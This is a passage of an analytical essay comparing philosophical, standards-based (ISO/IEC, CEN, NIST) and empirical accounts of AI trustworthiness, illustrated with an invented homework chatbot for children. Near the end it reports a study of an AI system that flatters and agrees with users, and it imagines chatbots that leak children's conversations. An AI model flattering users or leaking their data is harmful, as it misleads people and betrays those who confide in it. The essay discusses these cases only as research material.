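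Their own proposal is that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations. AI systems have obligations, in a thin sense, because they have functions. The function of a heart is to pump blood, so there are facts about how a heart should beat, whatever its motives (it has none). An artefact can get its function from two places:

- Its design function is what its designers intended it to do.
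- Its etiological function comes from its history. It is what earlier examples did that benefited people, and that helps to explain why such things still exist.

Cutting is a knife's function in both senses. When the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one. They imagine a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as designed but fails to do what such systems exist to do, so it is less trustworthy than one that recognises those tumours.

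Trustworthiness comes in degrees on this account. A system is maximally trustworthy on a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its obligations in that task. It is trustworthy without qualification in a given context if it comes close enough to that maximum on all the tasks that matter. The context determines which tasks matter and how close is close enough. An arithmetic teacher could therefore truthfully call the homework chatbot trustworthy, but a history teacher could not, because it gets most history questions wrong.

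The account also provides a basis for deciding whether to include a requirement. Simion and Kelp suggest that a credit-scoring system should be explainable because people who are refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. A diagnostic system may not need to explain as much to patients, since they might not understand the diagnosis even with a detailed explanation.

In their later reply, Kelp and Simion also question whether betrayal separates people from machines. They use Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may expect him to bring them tomorrow, but you cannot feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he never owed you any. They suggest that betrayal depends instead on expectations about what someone should do. People can have such expectations of AI, so perhaps AI can betray them. This seems to stretch the word, since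 few passengers would feel betrayed by a lift that breaks down, even though it has failed to do what it should.

Kelp and Simion have a better argument from ordinary speech. People say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's wreck, so anyone who restricts trust to people has to explain why so many speakers are wrong. Kelp and Simion also argue that an account of trustworthiness should allow for trustworthy AI, because patients may refuse help from a diagnostic system they do not trust, even if it detects some cancers better than doctors do. The risk that patients will refuse help is a good reason to show them how well the system works, but a weaker reason to think that "trustworthy" is the correct word for it.

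A harder problem is a system that performs a bad function well. J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise the case of YouTube's recommender system, which selects videos to keep people watching. It might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and Simion and Kelp's account would then seem to make it maximally trustworthy. Simion and Kelp first reply that trustworthiness is relative to a task. They think it is right to call the recommender trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching.

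The verdict is consistent but would not help a parent much. Suppose a company keeps a chatbot on the market because children talk to it for hours. If benefits to the company count, keeping children talking may be part of the chatbot's function, in which case the more compulsive they find it, the better it meets its obligations. Baier's analysis focuses on the child's welfare, which is what the parent is trusting the chatbot with.

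### O'Neill on well-placed trust

O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, meaning trust given to those who deserve it, rather than more trust. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, in a passage Ryan quotes, she writes that being trustworthy helps in gaining trust but is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for it. Misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust are both common, because some deceivers win trust and some honest people fail to. A campaign that simply increases trust may reduce misplaced mistrust, but it will also increase misplaced trust.

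A child who checked all of the homework chatbot's history answers and accepted its answers in other subjects would show less trust than the child who accepted nearly everything, but her trust would be better placed.

Aiming for well-placed trust makes little sense if each child's perception determines how trustworthy a system is for her. A company could then make the system more trustworthy only by raising her opinion of it, and a warmer voice would do that just as effectively as better history answers.

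Defining trustworthiness by requirements gives a standard for judging when trust is misplaced, but it is not enough for a company to meet those requirements. People also need evidence they can understand and check, or they will have no good way to tell its chatbot from a worse one. Reinhardt found that most guidelines treat trust as something to build, increase or promote. Only a few warn against blind or excessive trust, and they pay little attention to the person who has to decide whether to trust.

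O'Neill's point holds even if Ryan is right that AI should not be called trustworthy. Reliance, like trust, can be well placed or misplaced, and a child who relies on the chatbot for history has misplaced her reliance, whether or not she trusts it in Ryan's sense.

### Who trusts when the user is a child

In Baier's analysis of trust, one person trusts another with something she cares about. Parents trust a school with their daughter's education, and the school trusts a company with her conversations. In both cases, the adults entrust the child's good to someone else. Baier describes separated parents in this way, since each trusts the other with every aspect of the child's good.

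But children also trust for themselves. Baier thinks infants trust the adults who feed them before they can judge anyone, and that this trust usually lasts until somebody destroys it. She argues that any account that starts from infant trust must not require concepts or abilities that a child lacks. She adds that it takes "childhood innocence" to trust simply because someone encourages it, whereas most adults who hear "Trust me!" would want a reason. If she is right, a chatbot's friendly voice may be enough to keep a young child's trust. The child's trust is real and affects what she tells the chatbot and which answers she accepts, but it is poor evidence that the chatbot is trustworthy.

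Kelp and Simion give an example that separates the two points of view, although they use it for another purpose. Two nurseries have identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker each week. Kelp and Simion judge them equally trustworthy. If the difference is instead that one nursery serves more fruit, they are willing to call it more trustworthy, because nurseries have moral and social obligations to feed children well. These are a parent's judgements, and a four-year-old might well prefer the stickers. The requirements definition can support the parent's judgements, but the perception definition has to specify whether the parent's or the child's perception counts.

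Adults have good reasons to decide whether a young child should use a chatbot at all, since they can compare products, read a privacy policy and complain to a regulator. But their trust can also be misplaced. A parent may trust the school, which trusts the company's answers on a checklist, and nobody may have watched a child use the product. The chatbot may also go beyond what the parents agreed to. If they accepted it for homework and it advises their daughter about a quarrel with her best friend, it resembles the babysitter with the purple paint, even if the advice is good. The parents may never find out unless she tells them.

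Sometimes the child's interests conflict with what her parents want. Suppose the company sends parents a weekly copy of everything their children type to the chatbot. Some parents would trust the chatbot more for this, but a 14-year-old who had confided in it might feel betrayed by the company and by her parents. Baier includes privacy among the goods that trustworthy parents look after for a child, so the parents' approval does not settle whether the arrangement is acceptable.

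The arguments leave much of this unresolved. Neither Ryan nor Simion and Kelp discuss children who use AI, and Baier wrote about children's trust in people decades before chatbots were common. Research on adults also has gaps. Of the 172 papers that Duenser and Douglas reviewed, 21 discussed trust in connection with privacy and only 8 in connection with contestability, people's ability to challenge what a system does. A parent acting for a child needs both privacy and contestability, and a 14-year-old may need to challenge her parents' choice of chatbot as well as the chatbot's answers.

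## ISO and NIST: official definitions that bring in the user

Standards bodies need definitions that companies can test their products against. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on information technology. Their short vocabulary, *Trustworthiness* (2022), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". An advisory group of their joint technical committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, arrived at this wording by calling for contributions and looking for common elements. The definition applies to data, services and organisations as well as AI. It is still current, since ISO lists the vocabulary as published, with its review closed.

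### Expectations and verification

Expectations depend on people, so a chatbot can stop being trustworthy without any change to its software if pupils come to expect more of it. But whether it meets a given expectation can be checked objectively. ISO/IEC explain that verifiability includes measurability and proof by objective evidence. For example, if a teacher expects 75 correct answers in 100, a tester can count how many the chatbot gets right.

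The definition is therefore closer to the requirements definition than to the perception definition, except that the stakeholders supply the requirements. ISO/IEC give 15 example characteristics, from accountability to usability, and which of them apply depends on the context. Usability takes account of users' feelings because it includes their satisfaction. By contrast, ISO/IEC made safety independent of what people believe about a system. They took their definition from an older standard, which described safety as an "expectation that a system" will not endanger people, and changed this to a "property of a system".

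"Verifiable" is also weaker than "verified". A chatbot can meet the definition if someone could check its privacy protections, even if nobody has.

### Whose expectations count?

ISO's risk management standard defines a stakeholder as any person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe that it affects them. A six-year-old who talks to a chatbot is therefore a stakeholder, as are her parents, her school and the chatbot company's investors, who may expect her to keep using it.

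A company could make its product more trustworthy by warning everyone that it makes a lot of mistakes, because low expectations are easier to meet. If a pupil expects a chatbot to be wrong half the time, one that gets 60 answers in 100 right does better than he expected. Such a warning can also be honest and useful, since a child who knows that a chatbot is bad at history can check its history answers. An overview of trustworthiness in AI from ISO/IEC (2020) includes the heading "Managing expectations".

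If the child in the homework example expects every answer to be right, the chatbot fails to meet her expectations, because 20 answers in 100 are wrong. Her high opinion of the chatbot therefore makes it less trustworthy by ISO's wording, at least if hers are the expectations it has to meet, even though the same opinion makes it more trustworthy by the perception definition.

Some expectations are impossible to test. If a user expects the chatbot to like her, it is hard to see what objective evidence could show that it does. The definition doesn't specify whether every chatbot fails in this case or the tester should ignore the expectation.

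The definition also doesn't help when stakeholders disagree. If parents want a weekly copy of their 14-year-old daughter's conversations and she wants to keep them private, a system cannot meet both expectations. Almost no system would count as trustworthy if it had to meet every stakeholder's expectations, and almost all would if meeting one stakeholder's were enough.

Children can state some of their expectations. An eight-year-old might say that the chatbot should not tell her brother what she types, and an adult could turn this into a testable rule about who can read her conversations. She is unlikely to have expectations about how long the company stores her data, and a system cannot fail to meet an expectation that nobody has. In the same vocabulary, ISO/IEC define data quality by how well the data satisfies "stated and implied needs". If the definition of trustworthiness also mentioned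 implied needs, it would cover a child who has never heard of data protection.

### European standards in 2026

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. If the European Commission finds that a standard accurately reflects the law, it can publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this gives the standard a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

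The first such standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management and became applicable on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Like many of ALTAI's questions, the standard concerns the company more than the chatbot.

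A separate series is titled "AI trustworthiness framework", but none of its parts is finished. The table draws on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, and on the catalogue of DIN, the German standards institute, including *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and *AI Risk Management* (2026).

| Standard | Subject | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
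| EN 18286 | Quality management | Applicable since 14 October |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness framework: logging | Draft, submitted for comment in May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness framework: transparency | In development, with a German draft edition listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Trustworthiness framework: human oversight | Draft, German comment period ended 7 October |
| prEN 18229-4 | Trustworthiness framework: accuracy | Project began 4 August |
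| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, German comment period ended 11 November |

The standards are late. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up their development, and the European Union cited the delay when it amended the AI Act in 2026.

Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft on logging, does not define trustworthiness among its terms. DIN still lists an older, broader plan for part 1, which included a method for adapting general requirements to "specific stakeholders, domains or applications". That method could have covered children. The current draft is narrower, although other parts of the series may include such a method.

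The draft does contain a useful note that counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, whether or not the person is aware of it. The homework chatbot's leak would therefore count as harm even if the child never learned of it.

The experts who write these standards also decide, in effect, which expectations a company has to meet. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, has handled a case in which the complainant had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the diversity of the experts on their AI committee. According to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the standard-setting process more transparent. Transparency would let parents' groups see who is writing the rules,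 but it would not give children a representative.

### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken both approaches to trustworthiness. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
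- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

This definition is based on requirements, since users' trust is not on its list. The list resembles the seven European requirements but does not include human oversight or environmental well-being as separate characteristics.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, because a system that does not work is of little use however private or fair it is. It also warns that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, so excellent answers cannot make up for leaked data. NIST takes its description of safety from the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

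The framework has no pass mark. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, an overview for software architects, describes it as a process for managing risk, not a fixed set of controls. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary. An organisation has to decide how much each characteristic matters for a particular use.

NIST is revising the framework but has not yet replaced version 1.0. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear whether this will change the fairness characteristic. If it does, a system could come to count as trustworthy under the framework because the government changed the list of characteristics.

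### NIST's model of user trust

Two years before the framework, NIST published a draft that started from the user instead. In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, Stanton and Jensen (2021) argue that meeting technical requirements will not ensure that people adopt AI, because the user "ultimately places their trust in the system". They present their work as a complement to NIST's research on technical trustworthiness, but hold that technical trustworthiness influences trust only as far as the user perceives it.

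Their model describes a user *u*, a system *s* and a context *a*, such as a doctor, a diagnostic program and a critical care unit. It has six formulas:

| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| User trust | `T(u, s, a) = UTP(u) * PST(u, s, a)` | User trust potential times perceived system trustworthiness |
| Perceived system trustworthiness | `PST(u, s, a) = UX * PTT` | User experience times perceived technical trustworthiness |
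| Perceived technical trustworthiness | `PTT = Σ ptt_c` | The sum of the contributions of nine characteristics |
| Contribution of a characteristic | `ptt_c = p_c * s_c` | Its pertinence times its sufficiency |
| Pertinence | `p_c = q_c / Σ q_i` | The user's rating of its importance, divided by the sum of all nine ratings |
| Sufficiency | `s_c = m_c / r_a` | Its measured value divided by the risk in the context |

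User trust potential resembles what other researchers call propensity to trust, and may depend on a person's personality, culture, age and experience with AI. User experience mainly measures usability. Stanton and Jensen treat trust as a number from 0 to 1, the likelihood that the user will trust the system with the task. They stress that multiplying the quantities is only an illustration and that the real relationships between them need research.

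They compare the doctor with a student who uses a music recommendation program. Each user rates the importance of the nine characteristics from 1 to 10, and each system has a measured value for every characteristic, though all the numbers are invented.

| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Diagnostic system | Student's rating | Music system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
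| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |

The doctor's ratings add up to 65, so the pertinence of accuracy is 9/65, or 0.138. (The draft's figure of 0.1238 is an arithmetic error.) The risk is 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, so the sufficiency of 90% accuracy is 0.9/10, or 0.09. Accuracy therefore contributes 0.138 × 0.09, or about 0.012. For the student choosing songs, the pertinence is 9/44, or 0.205, and the risk is only 2, so the sufficiency of the same accuracy is 0.45. Its contribution is 0.092, over seven times as much as for the doctor.

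Stanton and Jensen do not add up the nine contributions, which total 0.074 for the diagnostic system and 0.288 for the music system. The diagnostic system is at least as good as the music system on every characteristic, yet its perceived technical trustworthiness is about a quarter as high.

Most of the difference comes from dividing by risk. Without that step, the totals would be 0.74 and 0.58, and the diagnostic system would score higher. At a risk of 10, even a perfect system cannot score above 0.1, so the doctor would have at most a one in ten chance of trusting it. People may well be slower to rely on a system when more is at stake without thinking less of it. Mayer and colleagues kept trust separate from perceived risk for this reason. Stanton and Jensen repeat the distinction in their review of earlier research, but their formula does not keep the two clearly separate.

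Adding up the characteristics is also odd because the diagnostic system loses only some points for having no accountability, even though the doctor gives accountability the highest possible rating. In the framework, however, one very weak characteristic can undermine the rest.

The model's treatment of risk is more worrying for children. A child who sees no danger in a chatbot would rate the risk at 1, so each of the chatbot's qualities would count ten times as much as for someone who rated the risk at 10. The formula predicts that users who overlook a danger will trust a system more. That may describe children accurately, but a user's failure to notice a danger is a bad reason to call the system trustworthy.

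NIST (2021) invited comments on the draft until 30 July 2021 and withdrew it on 4 January 2023, about three weeks before releasing the framework. NIST gave no reason and named no replacement in the withdrawal notice, so the timing does not show that it rejected the model in favour of the framework. It now keeps the project's web page "for historical purposes". The draft's seven research questions include how to rate risk and which scale to use for sufficiency, and nobody can use the formula to measure trust without answers to these.

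### One chatbot, three verdicts

Take the invented homework chatbot again, with 80 correct answers in 100 and all its errors in history, before it leaks anything.

The school expects the chatbot to give at least 75 correct answers and keep conversations private. A tester can verify both, so the chatbot is trustworthy by ISO's wording if the school's expectations are the ones that count.

A reviewer using the NIST framework would have to consider whether the chatbot is valid for each purpose the school intends. Because it answers only 5 of the 25 history questions correctly, she would probably conclude that it is not trustworthy for history homework, whatever its overall average.

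The formula in the NIST draft gives each user a separate trust score. Suppose a pupil cares only about accuracy and reliability, and rates their importance at 6 and 4. The system's measured values are 80% for accuracy and 95% for reliability, and she rates the risk at 1. Perceived technical trustworthiness is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.86. She loves the system's warm voice and trusts most technology, so her user experience is 0.95 and her user trust potential is 0.9. Her trust is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.86, or about 0.74. A classmate gives the same ratings but dislikes the voice and is wary of technology, so his user experience is 0.4 and his user trust potential is 0.5. His trust is about 0.17.

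Then the chatbot leaks the pupils' conversations.

| | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| ISO wording, using the school's expectations | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
| NIST framework | Not trustworthy for history | Not trustworthy for any subject |
| NIST draft | 0.74 for the pupil, 0.17 for her classmate | 0.74 and 0.17 |

The draft's figures stay the same because neither pupil gave privacy any weight. If they had, the formula would have lowered their trust as soon as the measured value for privacy fell, even if nobody had told them about the leak. This conflicts with Stanton and Jensen's own view that a system's qualities affect trust only to the extent that the user perceives them. To fit that view, the formula would need to use each pupil's estimate of the chatbot's privacy instead of the measured value.

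Under the ISO definition, whether the chatbot was trustworthy before the leak depends on whom the tester asks. If the school had stated its expectations more precisely, such as 75% in every subject, the chatbot would have met them only if it improved at history. The child who expects every answer to be right would have been disappointed with or without that improvement.

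## How adult users judge whether a system is trustworthy

Users cannot observe most of what makes a system trustworthy, so they infer it from the interface, the brand, a few answers and perhaps a certificate. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Trustworthiness Assessment Model to describe how they do this. Earlier work by Mayer and colleagues, and by Lee and See, explained what follows from a user's perception of a system, but not how the user forms it.

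The model adapts psychological research on how people judge one another. Someone who meets a talkative woman in colourful clothes may conclude that she is an extravert, although nobody can observe extraversion directly. Her clothes and talkativeness are cues, meaning evidence about a hidden quality.

### From a system's qualities to a user's behaviour

The process has six steps:

1. A system has characteristics, such as its accuracy on a set of test questions, its interface and the company behind it.
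2. A user has standards for such systems. The system's actual trustworthiness is how well its characteristics meet her standards for a particular task.
3. Cues about those characteristics reach her, such as an error message, a published accuracy figure or a colleague's recommendation.
4. She notices some of the cues and interprets them.
5. She forms a perception of the system's trustworthiness. It is as if she had a list of her standards and ticked those the system seems to meet, crossed out those it seems to fail and left the rest blank.
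6. If she has ticked enough of the list, she trusts the system. Whether she then relies on it depends on what she could gain or lose.

A person with a high propensity to trust needs fewer cues to judge a system trustworthy. The effects of these cues do not simply add up, because a single cue can change the person's overall judgment. The measured value for privacy affected trust directly in the NIST draft's formula, but here it can do so only through a cue that the user notices.

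Schlicker and colleagues identify four conditions for an accurate judgement. The homework chatbot could fail any of them.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Relevance: the cue indicates the quality in question | A warm voice is no evidence of correct history answers |
| Availability: the user has access to the cue | The company tells nobody about the leak |
| Detection: the user notices the cue | The error rate for each subject is behind a link that few parents open |
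| Utilisation: the user interprets the cue correctly and gives it the right weight | A parent takes "80% accurate" to mean 80% in every subject |

Utilisation often goes wrong even when the evidence is good. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments in which a few personal experiences with a system influenced lay people more than the results of large-scale tests did. Suppose the chatbot gets 20 of its 100 questions wrong, and each parent tries three of them, picked at random. About half of the parents will see no errors. Early errors also count for more than later ones, so a parent whose first question is about history may reject a chatbot that is excellent at arithmetic.

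A judgement can be justified without being accurate. A parent who reads the privacy policy and test results and weighs them sensibly will still be wrong if the company has hidden a leak. Schlicker and colleagues warn against accusing such users of poorly calibrated trust, since the remedy is to make the missing cue available.

Many of the cues that users rely on come from other people's judgements. For example, a developer tests a chatbot, a certifier reads the developer's report, a school sees the certificate and a parent hears that the school approves. Each applies their own standards. If the developer reported only accuracy, a parent who cares mostly about privacy may wrongly assume that somebody checked the chatbot's privacy. Some cues are deliberately false, like the data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

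### Whose standards count?

In this model, "actual trustworthiness" varies from user to user, so it differs from the requirements definition. A novice who wants a diagnostic system to do better than she would alone may be right to accept 85% accuracy, while an expert may need 95%. Two people with the same standard can also get different results. Suppose a user with light skin and a user with dark skin both want a program to classify melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90% accuracy. If it achieves 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it is trustworthy only for the user with light skin.

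The model still differs from the definition based on user perception, because a user can be wrong about whether a system meets her own standards. If she wants privacy and the chatbot secretly leaks her data, it is untrustworthy for her no matter how highly she rates it.

But if a user has no standard for privacy, the leak violates none of her standards. ISO's definition has the same gap. Under Schlicker and colleagues' definition, lowering one's standards also makes a system more trustworthy. They accept this and think it can be useful when people expect near perfection. They add that standards are not arbitrary, because law, culture and public debate influence them. This answer works better for adults than for a six-year-old, who may want only a friendly, quick chatbot.

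### A formula that includes perception

*A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness* (Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, 2024) makes observers' perceptions part of trustworthiness itself. It rephrases ISO's definition so that trustworthiness is an attribute people assign to a system when it meets their expectations, and it leaves out ISO's condition that somebody can verify that the system meets them.

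In their example, a robot has to pour water into a glass. An observer has a mental model of how it should move. If it moves awkwardly, she becomes less certain that it will succeed and trusts it less, whether or not it can actually pour. Their main formula combines her perception with the robot's real qualities:

`T = 1 / (1 + |Ti − Tp|)`

`T` is overall trustworthiness. `Ti` is intrinsic trustworthiness, the share of the qualities needed for the task that the system really has. `Tp` is perceived trustworthiness, which has its own formula:

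`Tp = (B / φ) × u`, where `u = exp(−γ × |B − φ|)`

`B` is the behaviour the observer sees and `φ` is the behaviour she expects. Her expectations depend on how transparent the system seems, whether its rules appear to come from people or from the machine, whether a human oversees it, and her personality and propensity to trust. The constant `γ` sets how much a mismatch between the two behaviours matters. Bisconti and colleagues call `u` perceived uncertainty, although its maximum value, 1, means the observer is least uncertain.

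One invented chatbot looks safe but is not. It explains its answers and displays a badge for teacher-checked answers, but no teacher checks them, and it leaks conversations. It has 2 of the 10 qualities it needs, so `Ti` is 0.2. Its users are impressed, so `Tp` is 0.9. The difference is 0.7, so `T` is 1/1.7, or 0.59. The table compares it with three other chatbots.

| Chatbot | Intrinsic | Perceived | Overall |
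|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and looks safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Unsafe but looks safe | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Safe but looks unsafe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Unsafe and looks unsafe | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

The formula has an advantage over the perception definition because it penalises a false appearance of safety. If a warmer voice raised the unsafe chatbot's perceived score to 1, its overall score would fall to 0.56.

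The problem is in the bottom row, where an unsafe chatbot gets a perfect score if everyone can see that it is unsafe. A company could therefore raise the score from 0.59 to 1 by admitting that its product leaks, without fixing the leak. The admission would be welcome, but nobody would call the product trustworthy because of it. The formula also gives the same score to a dangerous chatbot that people trust and a good one that they wrongly avoid.

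The formula measures how accurately people perceive a system, which Schlicker and colleagues distinguish from the system's trustworthiness. It also conflicts with the principle that Bisconti and colleagues say it reflects, that a system is more trustworthy the better it matches expectations. When the unsafe chatbot matches expectations better, `Tp` rises, the gap widens and `T` falls. Multiplying the result by `Ti` would lower the bottom row to 0.2, but a safe chatbot would still lose almost half its score because people misjudged it.

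Bisconti and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula covers only one observer at one moment and that expectations vary between cultures. They present the formula as a framework for future experiments, not as a tested measure.

### Do ethical requirements raise trust?

In *Trust and ethics in AI*, Choung, David and Ross (2022) surveyed 525 US adults in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, mostly with products such as voice assistants and smart doorbells in mind. Participants rated the importance of the seven European requirements. Accountability came first with an average of 4.03, followed by transparency at 3.97 and privacy at 3.93. Societal and environmental well-being came last but still averaged 3.76.

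These ratings explained little of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Choung and colleagues measured trust in how well AI works separately from trust in its "human-like" qualities of benevolence and integrity. They first accounted for age, gender, education and income, then added other factors in stages.

| Factor added | Extra variation explained in trust in how AI works | Extra variation explained in human-like trust |
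|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust, and trust in government and companies | 22% | 28% |
| Familiarity with AI products | 4% | 6% |
| Importance of the seven requirements | 6% | 2% |

The order of the stages matters because factors entered later are credited only with what the earlier ones left unexplained. More seriously, the survey measured how much people cared about the requirements, not whether any product met them. Someone who cares a great deal about privacy may distrust her smart speaker for that reason. The survey therefore cannot show that meeting the requirements raises trust, although it suggests that people come to a product with much of their trust already formed.

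Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. For *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* (2024), Sheir, Manzini and colleagues interviewed developers, users and others in 2021 and 2022 about delivery drones, soft robotic grippers and swarms of small robots. Participants cared about performance, reputation, appearance and social norms, but they cared most that developers be accountable for what their systems do. One participant would happily leave a coat with cloakroom robots if the operator promised to replace a lost coat within ten days, and explained that this meant trusting the operator and not the robots.

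The same participant said that with such a promise there was "nothing to lose". If so, the promise also reduces the need for trust, which by Lee and See's definition involves the possibility of harm. The promise works for a coat because the shop can replace it. Accountability after the event is less reassuring when a chatbot leaks a secret, because the company cannot take the secret back. The sample was also narrow, with 80% of participants men and 85% white, and Sheir and colleagues do not claim that it represents the public.

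People can form opinions about trustworthiness from very little information. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, showed more than 450 people short descriptions of 16 fictional systems and asked which system in each pair they would trust more. One participant disliked a system's data collection but expected the data to make it more accurate. The descriptions ranged in style from technical to excited news story, and the wording also affected some participants' judgements, although it could not indicate how well fictional systems worked.

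### Experiments that hold the answers constant

Researchers can test whether presentation alone changes trust by showing everyone the same answers and varying what surrounds them. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, did this with 500 US adults. All of them saw the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2. A control group of 116 saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, with examples.

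Average trust in AI assistants for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the control group and 2.73 among participants who read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium). Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using AI and ordinary web search for five kinds of task.

| Outcome | Effect of the cards (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
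|---|---|---|
| General trust in AI for health information | −0.45 | Yes |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | −0.14 | No |
| Preference for AI over search: medical questions | −0.29 | Yes |
| Preference for AI over search: living with a condition | −0.30 | Yes |
| Preference for AI over search: therapeutic support | −0.25 | Borderline |
| Preference for AI over search: healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | No |
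| Preference for AI over search: companionship | −0.07 | No |

Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards did (*d* = −0.26). Adding an explanation of why language models make mistakes made no clear difference. Companionship was the only task for which participants consistently preferred AI to search, with or without the cards.

The lower trust may be justified, since the cards described real weaknesses and, in the control group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most. But Zhou and colleagues did not test whether participants became better at telling good answers from bad ones, and the cards did not make them feel more able to decide when to rely on AI. Some participants may also have reported less trust because, after rating a series of warnings, they could guess what the researchers expected.

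*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that tended to flatter users and agree with them, in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. A label that disclosed only that the system was AI had no measurable effect on how people perceived it. A label that described both the sycophancy and its effects slightly lowered the perceived quality of the responses (*d* = −0.14), just under the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Participants felt just as well understood and cared for, and the labels did little to reduce the influence of the AI's advice, which suggests that users can think slightly less of a system and still follow it.

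*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with three ways to display a language model's uncertainty, from individual words or parts of words up to the whole answer. Participants' average confidence in the model's answers ranged from 3.44 to 3.62 out of 5, with no significant difference between the displays. But they were more confident when the model was correct than when it was wrong, so their perceptions contained some information about its accuracy.

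*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving their decisions. Access to sources may help users spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when the sources barely support the answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes research in which users trusted answers with references even when the references were irrelevant or invented. Fluent language and a confident tone can also make a model seem more competent than it is. The direction of these effects is clearer than their size in current chatbots.

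Certificates and trust labels have mixed effects on users' trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels raised trust in AI and another that found no increase. One proposed explanation is that labels help most with moderately trustworthy systems and less with very good or very bad ones. People may also overestimate how much labels affect them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports that about 71% of investors who had used automated financial advisers called certification very important when choosing one, but it also cites experiments in which labels had no effect.

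### How much a high rating proves

Adults' ratings of a system's trustworthiness are some evidence of how well it works. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust across five categories of AI. They also cite work in which trust fell quickly after algorithms made mistakes, especially on tasks that looked easy. Users can notice such mistakes, but not a secret sale of their data.

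Even when users can partly observe a quality, their ratings are weaker evidence of it if something else also raises them. Suppose 80% of users rate accurate chatbots highly and 40% rate inaccurate ones highly. A high rating is then twice as likely for an accurate chatbot. If every company adds a confident tone and these figures rise to 95% and 90%, a high rating is almost no evidence of accuracy, although users are happier with both kinds of chatbot. The numbers are invented, but the experiments on citations and explanations are reason to expect some effect of this kind.

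Defenders of the perception definition can accept all of these results and say that the risk cards made AI assistants less trustworthy for the people who read them. Saying that those people had trusted AI too much requires another standard, such as the accuracy of the answers. Everett and colleagues similarly warn that evidence about how people trust AI does not settle how much they should trust it.

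The definition of trustworthiness has to depend partly on what people want the word for. A company forecasting how many adults will use its chatbot may need only their ratings, but a school deciding whether to give the same chatbot to its pupils also needs to know about the leak.

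## A storytelling agent for children, judged by both definitions

*Challenges and opportunities in translating ethical AI principles into practice for children* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 188 AI systems for children. Developers had evaluated almost all of them only by technical measures, such as accuracy. Accuracy does not show whether a six-year-old thinks a system is alive, or what she will tell it.

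*Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children* (Escobar Planas, 2024) describes two versions of an agent that makes up stories with children. The developers scored both versions with ALTAI, and 49 children then each talked to one of them. We can use these results to apply both the requirements definition and the perception definition to the same two systems.

### Adapting ALTAI to children

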